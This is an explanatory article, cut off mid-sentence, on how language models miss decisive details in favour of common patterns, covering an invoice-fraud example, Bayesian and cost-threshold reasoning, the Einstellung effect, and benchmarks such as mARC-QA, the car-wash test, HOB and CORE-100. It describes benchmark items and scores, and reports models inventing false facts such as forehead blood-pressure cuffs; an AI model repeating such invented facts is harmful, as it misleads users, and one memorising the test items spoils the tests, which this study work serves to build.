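# Rare decisive details overridden by common patterns in language model reasoning

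## What it means to override a decisive detail

Language models sometimes give the ordinary answer to a case that looks ordinary but has one detail that makes it exceptional. Suppose an accounts clerk pastes an invoice into a chat assistant and asks whether to pay it. The supplier is familiar, the goods have arrived and the amount matches the order, but the bank account number differs from the one on every earlier invoice. The assistant could tell the clerk to pay, or to hold the payment and call the supplier on a number already on file, because a changed account number is a known sign of payment fraud.

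The account number is the decisive detail, meaning a piece of the input that settles the answer, or strongly shifts it, against what the rest of the input suggests. The rest fits a common pattern, the routine invoice. The matching amount is a surface cue, a salient feature that points towards paying. The shortcut answer is "pay it", which fits the common pattern but leaves out the decisive detail. The much-discussed question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash has the same structure. The short distance is a surface cue for walking, and the decisive detail is that the car has to get there too.

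Some decisive details settle the matter by logic. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions written to pair a familiar association with a fact that rules it out. One question uses the link between anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, and bleeding in the brain, but the patient it describes has no brain. This patient cannot have such bleeding, however often anticoagulants cause it in others. Kim and colleagues call a fact of this kind a "decisive blocker".

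Other questions in the same set require a judgement of degree, whereas a single deduction settles the question about the missing brain. In these questions, a laboratory value sits at or just past the usual cut-off for treatment, but the context changes the baseline against which a doctor should read it, so it is often better to wait or find out more. The reader has to judge how far the context moves the cut-off. The invoice also requires a judgement of degree, because the new account number is strong but not conclusive evidence of fraud, since honest suppliers do change banks.

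### How far strong evidence should move the answer

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, which is how common a condition or outcome is, ignoring the details of the case. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the detail is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The posterior odds are the odds a careful reasoner should assign after taking the detail into account.

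Suppose, using invented figures, that one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 999. Half of fraudulent invoices carry a new account number, compared with one in 1,000 genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 divided by 0.001, or 500. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 500 to 999, a probability of about 33%. Counting gives the same answer. Among a million invoices, 500 fraudulent ones and 999 genuine ones would carry a new account number, as the clerk's invoice does, so about a third of such invoices are fraudulent.

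Now let a model give the detail too little weight. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which makes "too little weight" easier to define:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The log-odds of two answers are the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and zero means they are equally likely. In natural logarithms, the invoice's log-odds of fraud start at −6.9, and the new account number adds 6.2, which gives −0.7, or the same 33% as before. If the model adds only half of the 6.2, it ends at −3.8, a probability of about 2%. Halving the logarithm takes the square root of the ratio, so the model treats evidence with a strength of 500 as if its strength were about 22. The 2% is still about twenty times the base rate of 0.1%, so an observer who saw only that increase might think the model had given the detail proper weight.

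Whether the difference between 33% and 2% matters depends on what the clerk stands to lose. Holding a genuine invoice is a false alarm and costs a telephone call and some delay. Paying a fraudulent one is a miss and costs the money. If *p* is the probability of fraud, holding the payment has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the false-alarm cost, and paying has an expected cost of *p* times the miss cost. Holding is the cheaper choice whenever *p* reaches a threshold:

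threshold = false-alarm cost ÷ (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the formula this way for any classifier that chooses between two classes. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The clerk should hold the payment because the correct probability, 33%, is far above the threshold, but the model recommends paying because its estimate is only 2%. With the cost of one telephone call as the unit, the expected cost at 33% is 6.7 for paying and 0.7 for holding. At 2%, it is 0.4 for paying and 1.0 for holding.

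The clerk should therefore telephone even though the invoice is probably genuine. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treats this as the central point of his subject and gives a similar example: a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Doctors use the same formula in reverse to work out from a patient's choices how bad he considers each kind of error. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) explain in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower one, counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

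### Why the common answer is often right

If one invoice in 1,000 is wrong, a clerk who pays them all without reading them is right 999 times. Ling and Sheng discuss the same situation in machine learning, where a classifier trained on data with very few positive examples tends to label everything negative. They argue that this is often the right thing to do, and that more elaborate methods rarely beat it, if both kinds of error are equally serious and new cases arrive in the same proportions as the training cases. Engineers had often regarded it as a defect. It is a bad policy when misses are more serious than false alarms, or when positive cases are more common than they were in training.

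A wrong answer alone therefore does not show that a model has underweighted anything. If a clerk correctly estimates a 33% chance of fraud and the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and paying is the correct decision. One in three of these payments will go to a thief, even though the clerk reasoned correctly.

Even when paying is clearly the wrong decision, several errors could lead the model to recommend it. The model may have halved the weight of the account number. It may have given the number its full weight but started from too low a base rate, since prior odds of about 1 to 22,000 lead to the same 2%. (Whether the prompt states the base rate or the model supplies one learned in training also matters.) Or the model may have arrived at 33% and then treated a lost payment as no worse than a wasted call. Base rates and costs are interchangeable in these calculations, as Ling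 and Sheng point out, because doubling the base rate of the rare class changes the decision in the same way as doubling the cost of missing it. The recommendation is the same in all these cases, so an experimenter who wants to attribute the error to the detail's weight has to vary the detail and hold everything else constant.

When a detail settles a question by logic, overriding it is harder to excuse. Diagnosing bleeding in an absent brain is unreasonable whatever the base rate of bleeding and however one weighs the possible errors. Such cases are therefore cleaner tests, though they are less like what most users ask.

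### Where a model can lose the detail

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, teaching it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model assigns a probability to each possible token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. This favors frequent continuations, but it also reinforces any use of the preceding text that improves the prediction, so pretraining does not by itself force a model to give the common answer. Further training then turns the text predictor into an assistant.

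Language models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. At each position, the model computes weights over the earlier positions and draws information from them in proportion to those weights. An account number near the top of an invoice can therefore affect an answer many lines below. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps become part of the text it continues from, so a detail that appears in them has a second chance to influence the answer.

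The detail can have no effect on the answer. The new account number is in the input, but the model's answer doesn't depend on anything it computes from that number, so the log-odds of "pay" versus "hold" are the same as they would be with the old one. In Bayesian terms, the model behaves as if the likelihood ratio were 1.

The detail can also register but be outweighed. The new number pushes the log-odds towards holding the payment, but the familiar supplier and matching amount keep them in favour of paying. The 2% estimate is an example. A user who saw only the answer could not tell this case from one where the model failed to register the number at all.

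Finally, a reasoning model may state the detail and then discount it. It writes that the account number has changed, adds that companies change banks all the time, and recommends payment. The error is easy to miss because the remark about banks is true. But the likelihood ratio of 500 already accounts for honest changes of bank, since its denominator includes genuine invoices with new numbers, so using them again as a reason to discount the new number counts them twice.

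An example from mARC-QA is close to this last kind of loss. One question involves measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose to recheck the pressure, the usual response to a doubtful reading, on the grounds that specialised cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. No such cuffs exist. Kim and colleagues interpret the answer as following a familiar routine against common sense, and the imaginary cuff does remove the obstacle of the missing limb. But o1 may instead have reasoned sensibly from a false premise about medical equipment. The same premise led DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, to a wrong answer.

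Missing knowledge is a different fault from all three losses, and the remedy is to supply the fact. A model that has never learned that fraudsters send invoices with altered bank details may detect the new account number but have no reason to give it weight. If the model can explain this type of fraud when asked about it directly, yet still recommends payment, missing knowledge is a poor explanation, and the detail was lost in one of the three ways.

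Kim and colleagues tried to rule out ignorance by restricting the questions to broadly taught, early clinical knowledge. They kept a question only if a majority of three physicians judged it reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five physicians who then took the test averaged 66%. The four best models, all from around the end of 2024, scored between 48% and 52%, and most of the others did worse. The screening makes ignorance less likely as a general explanation, but ignorance could still explain an error on any particular question, as the forehead cuff shows. The researchers also put each question to a model 15 times and used the agreement among its answers to measure its confidence. By that measure, even the best models were overconfident.

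### The Einstellung effect

People also carry familiar solutions into cases that do not fit them. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set or attitude, and the standard demonstration is a series of experiments with water jars that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. The participant has three jars of known size and must measure out a given quantity of water. Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, print a later version of the problems, adapted in part from Luchins's own:

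| Stage | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | Habitual method (B − A − 2C) | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | none intended |
| Both methods work | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 6 = 18 | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| Only the short method works | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 39 − 14 − 16 = 9 | 14 − 8 = 6 |

After a run of practice problems, most of Luchins's participants kept using the long method where a short one was available, which only meant some extra pouring. The last type of problem is more revealing because it looks like the earlier ones, but the habitual method gives the wrong quantity. Many participants declared it insoluble. A control group that had not done the practice problems solved it quickly, which shows that the task was within people's ability and that the earlier experience got in the way. The restriction to elementary medicine was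 meant to serve the same purpose in Kim and colleagues' study.

Expertise only partly protects people from missing a decisive detail. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a chess position that contains a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. The researchers asked strong players for the shortest win. Half of the International Masters, 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the weakest group, found it. When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar mate no longer worked, every player found the shorter one. The familiar solution had lowered the players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game.

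Recordings of eye movements suggest how this happens. Another group of Candidate Masters sincerely but wrongly said that they were looking for alternatives to the familiar mate, while their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that belonged to it. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that once a person recognises a situation as familiar, the matching knowledge steers attention towards whatever fits, and the person overlooks or dismisses facts that do not. They add that this habit is normally efficient, and that people without it would have to meet every situation as if for the first time. The resemblance to how a model can lose a detail is suggestive, but human attention and a language model's attention mechanism have little in common.

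The Einstellung effect is weaker when the familiar move is a blunder. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave 17 experts and 17 novices positions with a tempting familiar move. When that move was good but not the best, 8 players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too. A model that recommends paying a fraudulent invoice is making a blunder, the kind of error the chess experts avoided, so comparing it with human experts makes the model look somewhat better than it should.

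Kim and colleagues nevertheless use the term for language models, and trace the effect to next-token prediction, which they think favours completions that are common in the training text. Their experiment records which answers the models chose but does not test that explanation, and they acknowledge that expert review does not show that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. The human results are a further complication, because most of the five physicians were wrong on 20 of the 100 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20. Its explanations for those nine appeared to respect constraints in the question that most of the physicians had missed.

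## Testing whether the detail changes the answer

The car-wash question dates from February 2026, when a user of the social network Mastodon asked four leading language models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The question went viral, partly because the right answer takes one step of reasoning and no special knowledge.

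In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the same question to each model for Opper, a company that connects developers to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first call, 11 models chose driving, the correct answer, and 42 chose walking. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five chose driving every time, 33 never did, and 15 varied. "Drive" made up 106 of these 530 answers, or 20%, almost the same share as in the first round, but six of the 11 models that were right at first did not answer correctly every time.

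The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better.

Models released a few months later still disagreed. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of 50 models that was online by June 2026, 36 of the 49 votes were for walking. Another Opper poll with the same title covered 35 models and split 22 to 12 for walking. Some smaller polls called each model once. In one Opper poll, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose driving, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 chose walking. GPT-5.5 chose walking in a second Opper poll and driving in a third, so a single call is weak evidence of how often a model gets the question right.

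### The right answer for the wrong reason

Two of the 11 models that first chose driving were Sonar and Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity. Their argument was that walking burns calories, that producing the food to replace them takes energy, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In all ten repeats, Sonar gave the same argument but concluded "walk". Sonar Pro chose driving in four of its repeats, because of the calories rather than the need to have the car there.

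The reverse also happens. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a condition in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question 20 times after a long set of standing instructions. Six answers recommended driving and seven mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two did both. So four answers recommended driving without mentioning the constraint, and five mentioned it without recommending driving. (A list of phrases identified the mentions, so it may have missed some.)

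In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* describes a run in which the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in its written steps, then began treating the question as a riddle and answered "walk". Both models stated the decisive detail and then discounted it.

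Reading a model's reasons helps, but a model can write a reason that had little influence on its choice. Changing the detail is a more direct test. Suppose the user only wants to collect a gift card from the car wash. The distance is the same, but the car can stay at home, so walking is sensible. A model that recommended driving because the car had to be washed should recommend walking here. If it still recommends driving, its first answer may have come from a general preference for driving.

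### Scoring two prompts together

A paired test uses two nearly identical prompts, one with the decisive detail and one without, and scores them together. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) developed the most detailed tests of this kind for everyday questions. It was released in March 2026 and later revised heavily. The results below come from the revised version unless the March version is named.

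Li and colleagues study constraints that the prompt leaves unstated, such as the need to have the car at the car wash. A constraint is "active" in the original prompt and "removed" in its partner. Two probabilities describe a model's behaviour:

- p_A is the probability that the model chooses the exceptional action, such as driving, when the constraint is active.
- p_R is the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed.

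For the invoice in the previous section, p_A is how often the assistant advises holding the payment when the account number is new, and p_R is how often it does so when the number is the usual one. The miss rate is therefore 1 − p_A, and the false-alarm rate is p_R. The difference between the two probabilities is the model's selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

An assistant that holds every payment catches every fraud, but its selectivity is zero because p_A and p_R are both 1. An assistant that pays every invoice also has a selectivity of zero. A selectivity of 1 requires the assistant to hold every payment with a new number and no others.

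Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of prompt, and it follows directly from selectivity:

balanced accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) ÷ 2 = (1 + S) ÷ 2

An unpaired test, which contains only the exceptional cases, measures p_A alone. Subtracting balanced accuracy from p_A shows how far the unpaired score overstates it:

p_A − (1 + S) ÷ 2 = (p_A + p_R − 1) ÷ 2

The right-hand side is positive when p_A and p_R add up to more than 1, meaning the model chooses the exceptional action in more than half of its answers across the pairs. A general lean towards driving, calling an expert or holding a payment therefore raises an unpaired score, while a lean towards the ordinary action lowers it.

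On Li and colleagues' validated pairs, described below, GPT-5.4 chose the exceptional action in 91.6% of answers when the constraint was active and in 30.6% when it was not. Its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.610) ÷ 2, or 80.5%. The unpaired score of 91.6% overstates its balanced accuracy by (0.916 + 0.306 − 1) ÷ 2, or 11.1 percentage points.

Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious and the two kinds of case as equally common, but neither is true of invoices. If one case in 100 were exceptional and GPT-5.4 kept the same rates, then in 10,000 cases it would miss about 8 exceptions and raise about 3,000 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of error is, so p_A and p_R are more useful to someone deploying a model than either summary score.

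### BrainBench, an unpaired test

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models from the Claude and GPT families on 100 brainteasers, five in each of 20 categories. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and another asks whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. Questions like these, with an implicit physical constraint, were among the hardest, and the models averaged 40% on them. Overall scores ranged from 39.7%, for GPT-4o and its smaller version, to 80.3%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking.

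These questions have no partner versions in which the car or boat can stay behind. If every question were a choice between two actions, a score of 80.3% would be compatible with any p_R from 0 to 1, and so with a balanced accuracy anywhere from 40% to 90%. A model that always chose to take the vehicle would get the rental car and boat questions right regardless of why the vehicle was needed. Low scores are easier to interpret, since GPT-4o got none of the physical-constraint questions right and so clearly missed something, however it would have answered the partner versions.

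Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people, but did not measure how well people do on them. The 71.5% in Rapidata's survey suggests that this assumption needs checking. The number of runs is also unclear. The paper describes ten runs of each question but counts 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs per question.

### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

The larger of Li and colleagues' two test sets is the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. Its prompts combine a surface cue with a constraint that makes the shortcut answer fail. The cue may be a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a name that sounds right for the job. The constraints fall into five families:

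- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the chosen means cannot do the job, such as carrying a sofa home on foot.
- Validity: something the plan depends on is not the case, such as driving when a tyre is flat.
- Scope: the business does not offer the service.
- Procedure: a required step or time window has not been met, for instance because the shop is closed.

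HOB has 500 prompts. Of these, 142 have an active constraint and 141 are rewrites with the constraint removed. Some of the others serve as controls, and the rest vary the strength of the cue or how openly the prompt states the constraint. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another language model graded the answers.

With the constraint active, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. Presence constraints were by far the hardest, at 61.5%, while the other four families averaged between 81.7% and 93.3%. The car-wash question tests a presence constraint, so it makes models look worse at noticing constraints than they generally are.

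Accuracy fell as the cue got stronger. Across 19 scenarios with three versions each, it was 84.3% with a weak cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one, as expected if the cue and the constraint compete to determine the answer. But in the car-wash example, the weak cue is a distance of two miles, and a model that didn't account for needing the car there might well recommend driving anyway. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the usual rule of driving longer distances.

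The rewrites were poorly matched to the originals. In one pair, the original describes a driver who wants the car washed before a road trip, and the rewrite describes someone collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two prompts differ in the errand, the occasion and the wording, as well as in whether the car is needed. On average, a rewrite differed from its original by 10.2 words in length. Models averaged 73.9% on the rewrites, about ten points lower than on the originals, but any of these changes could have contributed to the drop.

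### One hundred validated pairs

Li and colleagues built a second set, CORE-100, to isolate the constraint. It has 100 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ in a single fact, and the average difference in length is a quarter of a word. Five trained raters answered each prompt, and a pair qualified only if at least four preferred the exceptional action with the constraint and the ordinary action without it. Two auditors also had to agree that nothing else had changed.

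Li and colleagues kept 100 of 141 candidate scenarios. They excluded 24, most of them because they failed validation again after a rewrite. Another 17 failed the third and last round of rating, and the researchers dropped them because they already had their 100. One of the 41 was excluded because it assumed that jewellers do not replace watch batteries, when many do. CORE-100 therefore tests details that settle the answer and leaves out those that only make it more or less likely.

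Ten models answered each prompt seven times in July 2026, so the results don't include models released that autumn. The models tested chose between two labelled actions, so a simple program could score nearly every answer. The last two columns of the table show the number of pairs in which a model's most frequent choice was the same for both prompts.

| Model | p_A | p_R | S | Exceptional action both times | Ordinary action both times |
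|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 19 | 14 |
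| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 39 | 19 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – | – |

The error in the car-wash question, missing a constraint that applies, is called under-activation. The opposite error, over-activation, is choosing the exceptional action when the constraint is absent. The ten models over-activated in 216 of their 1,000 pairs and under-activated in 62. Every model over-activated more often than it under-activated.

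Pairing also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 would come first on an unpaired test because it never missed an active constraint, but it ranks fourth by selectivity because in 19 pairs it chose the exceptional action even when no constraint required it. DeepSeek R1 would be only fifth on an unpaired test but is second by selectivity, while GPT-5.4 drops two places to ninth.

The best model was about as selective as the human raters. The human raters' selectivity of 0.867 is somewhat high, though, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which pairs to keep. A new group of raters would probably score a little lower. The scenarios concern everyday preferences, and Li and colleagues did not ask experts to check the ones that touch on medicine, law or finance.

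Presence constraints, the car-wash type, were the hardest here too. Selectivity averaged 0.540 on them and between 0.717 and 0.782 on the other families. GPT-5.4 chose the exceptional action in only 47% of answers where a presence constraint was active, but in 100% of such answers for every other family. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none of the presence constraints.

Li and colleagues also added a sentence stating the constraint outright. This raised accuracy on the active prompts from 80.4% to 96.7% for Llama 4 Scout and from 87.4% to 98.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. A neutral sentence of similar length and form made almost no difference, so the gain came from the content of the sentence. These models could use the constraint when they had it in front of them, but sometimes failed to work it out for themselves. (Prompts meant to improve the models' reasoning did much less, with one reliable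 gain in twelve planned tests.)

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used an earlier set of 100 scenarios from HOB and classed GPT-5.4 as balanced and GPT-OSS-120B as under-activating. On the validated pairs, however, both models over-activate more than they under-activate. Both the scenarios and the grading method changed between the two studies, so it is hard to say which produced the difference.

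### How a grader can reverse the result

Free-text answers are harder to score than a choice between two labels, and researchers often have another language model score them. Li and colleagues tested how the grader's instructions affect the result. They took 480 answers that the scoring program had already marked, 120 for each version of the prompts, and had GPT-5.4 grade them twice.

In one round, the grader's instructions described the constraint as it applied in the active prompt, even when the answer responded to the prompt without it. This is like telling a grader that the car must be at the car wash and then giving it an answer about collecting a gift card. The grader agreed with the program on all 360 answers to the other versions, but on only 25 of the 120 answers to the constraint-removed prompts. The models had answered 96 of those 120 correctly, and the grader marked 95 of the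 96 wrong.

In the other round, the instructions did not assume that the constraint applied, and the same grader agreed with the program on all 480 answers. So GPT-5.4 could grade the answers, and the misleading description caused the errors. Under the first set of instructions, an accuracy of 80% on the constraint-removed prompts would have appeared as less than 1%, and the models would have seemed to over-activate almost every time.

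HOB's grader used the same kind of instructions, but they correctly stated that the constraint had been removed. Its grades were still least reliable on those prompts. Two people independently graded a sample and agreed with the grader on 87% and 75% of the constraint-removed answers, compared with 89% to 97% of the other answers. HOB's figures for over-activation are therefore less certain than its figures for missed constraints.

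### How distance shifts the preference

Selectivity counts choices, so it cannot register a change in preference that is too small to change the choice. Li and colleagues measured such changes in seven open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. After each question they added the word "Final:" and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is the log-odds of walking:

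s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. The model writes nothing before the score is taken, so the score captures its preference before any written reasoning.

The researchers asked about washing a car, filling its tank and replacing a flat tyre, each at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. They counted driving as correct for all three errands at every distance, although the tyre errand is questionable because HOB itself lists driving on a flat tyre as an example of an invalid plan. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where the answer should depend on the distance.

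If the need for the car decides a model's answer, its car-wash curve should be flat and below zero, because driving is right at any distance. If the errand has no effect, the car-wash curve should match the coffee-shop curve. The actual curves had similar shapes but different heights. In all 21 combinations of seven models and three errands, the errand curve's correlation with the coffee-shop curve was at least 0.80. Every errand curve was also lower on average, which means the errand moved the model towards driving.

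For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop at 10 metres, which means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For the car wash it scored 4.9, or about 130 to 1. Washing the car cut the odds of walking to about a thirtieth, but the model still overwhelmingly preferred to walk. It first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop. A test that recorded only its choices at 10 metres would give it a selectivity of zero and wrongly suggest that the errand had no effect.

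Writing f(d) for the coffee-shop score at distance d, a shifted curve and a flat one look like this:

shifted: s(d) = f(d) − k

flat: s(d) = −c

In the first equation, the need for the car contributes a fixed amount k, which a short enough distance can outweigh. The second equation has no term for distance, so its curve is flat. Only the flat curve is right when a detail logically settles the question. The need for the car does this, because the car must be at the car wash to be washed, however short the distance.

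A model can give the right answer even when the detail only shifts its curve. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six phrasings of the car-wash question at 100 metres, and was the only one of the seven models to favour it in any. Yet its car-wash curve closely followed its coffee-shop curve, with a correlation of 0.92. It only weakly preferred walking to the coffee shop, so a modest shift reversed the choice. In Wunderlich's test, which used 50 metres and a written reason, the same model chose driving in one run out of ten.

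The correlation alone is limited evidence because it compares the shapes of the two curves and ignores how steep they are. A nearly flat curve with a slight slope could also correlate strongly with the coffee-shop curve. The crossing points are better evidence. On the car-wash question, six of the seven models switched from walking to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although distance should not have affected the answer.

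Most models consistently followed some constraints. When Li and colleagues varied the price advantage of a business that could not provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price. When they varied how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase, four of six did so at every distance. These models' curves still rose and fell with those of the comparison questions, but stayed on the side of zero that corresponds to the correct choice.

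### What changed after March 2026

The most striking figure in the March version was that distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much influence on the answer as the goal of washing the car. Li and colleagues had replaced each part of the prompt in turn and compared how much the score moved. The revised version reports the ratios separately for three kinds of replacement, and they vary widely:

| Replacement | Goal becomes | Distance becomes | Ratio of distance effect to goal effect |
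|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | a blank | a blank | 1.3 to 37.1 |
| Vaguer phrase | "take care of something" | "not far from my home" | 0.5 to 18.7 |
| Opposite | "buy a coffee" | "100km away from my home" | 4.2 to 38.2 |

The March range matches the results of the last method for the six models tested at the time. That method multiplies the distance by a thousand, and there is no natural way to say what change of errand would be equally large. In GPT-OSS-120B, the goal had about twice the effect of the distance with the vaguer phrases. Li and colleagues now use the ratio only as a rough ranking of the two influences.

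The March version also reported that no model exceeded 75% on HOB when all ten answers to a prompt had to be correct. That result included controls and prompts without active constraints. On prompts with active constraints alone, seven of the 14 models exceeded 75%, and the best reached 84.5%. The earlier finding that stronger cues did not reliably lower accuracy also reversed when the researchers compared versions of the same scenarios.

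GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B were the only models to do better on HOB's rewrites, which remove the constraint, than on its originals. The March version described this pattern as consistent with genuine reasoning, but overlooking constraints also produces it, because a model that tends to give the ordinary answer will be right more often once the constraint is gone. GPT-OSS-120B ranked eighth of ten models by selectivity on CORE-100, which did not include GPT-OSS-20B.

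The automatic grader also agreed with human graders less than first reported. The March version gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A new check on 300 answers found a kappa of 0.79. Two human graders agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.84, so part of the disagreement came from answers that were hard to classify.

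## How training frequency favours the common answer

A common explanation for shortcut answers is that the ordinary case appears far more often in training text than the exception does. Suppose a certain phrase occurs 21 times in that text, with "walk" after it 20 times and "drive" once. Each time, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "walk" a probability of *p* and "drive" the rest, its total penalty for the phrase is

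−20 log p − log(1 − p)

The training loss is smallest when *p* is 20/21, so the model learns to copy the frequencies and gives odds of 20 to 1 for walking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more generally that pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its training text, and that errors arise from the fit itself.

The calculation treats all 21 occurrences as the same context, though. If the single "drive" came after a mention of a dirty car, the model could lower its penalty further by giving "drive" a high probability in that context alone. So frequency leads to a wrong answer only when the model fails to distinguish the exceptional context from the ordinary ones, for instance because the training data contains too few exceptions.

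Simple counts explain much of what models learn. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints, or copies of models saved at different points in training. They compared the probability each checkpoint gave to a word with three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Early in training, when word frequency had the most influence, the three together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. The figure then fell, but after the earliest steps it was never below half. Larger models moved further from single-word frequency, though they still gave common words more probability than the longer sequences justified.

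Part of this correlation is appropriate, because common words are more likely to come next. Counts also explain less as training goes on. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studied how models learn to link words describing a scene to words in speech about it. The models first relied on how often the words occurred together, but co-occurrence could not account for their later gains.

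### Shortcut learning and "Embers of Autoregression"

The frequency account belongs to a line of work on shortcut learning, much of it from around 2020. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that an AI system's strong performance often comes from a simple rule that usually correlates with the task, and that the system fails when the correlation does not hold. This describes the car-wash error well, but it does not predict which simple rule a model will learn.

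*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued more specifically that researchers should start from what language models are trained to do, which is predict the next word of internet text. It predicted that a model should therefore do better when the answer is a probable piece of text, even on a task with one correct answer. The probability of the input should also matter, but less. Experiments supported these predictions. For example, models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a likely sequence.

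The same team later tested whether training for reasoning removes the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's o1 to decode messages in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model decoded 92% of messages correctly when the hidden text was of the most probable kind and 47% when it was of the least probable, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

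Training for reasoning made o1 much less sensitive to task frequency than earlier models, but did not remove the effect. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens for the second letters. Differences in accuracy reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

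### Experiments with known frequencies

Outsiders cannot count how often a pattern appeared in a commercial model's training data. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements fell into two groups, each with its own answer. The two groups shared most of their tokens, and only a short part of each statement showed which group it belonged to. One group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other.

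The researchers then prompted each model with a statement from the rarer group and recorded how often it gave the answer of the commoner one. They divided this by how often the model answered correctly for the commoner group. The resulting error rate R rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P:

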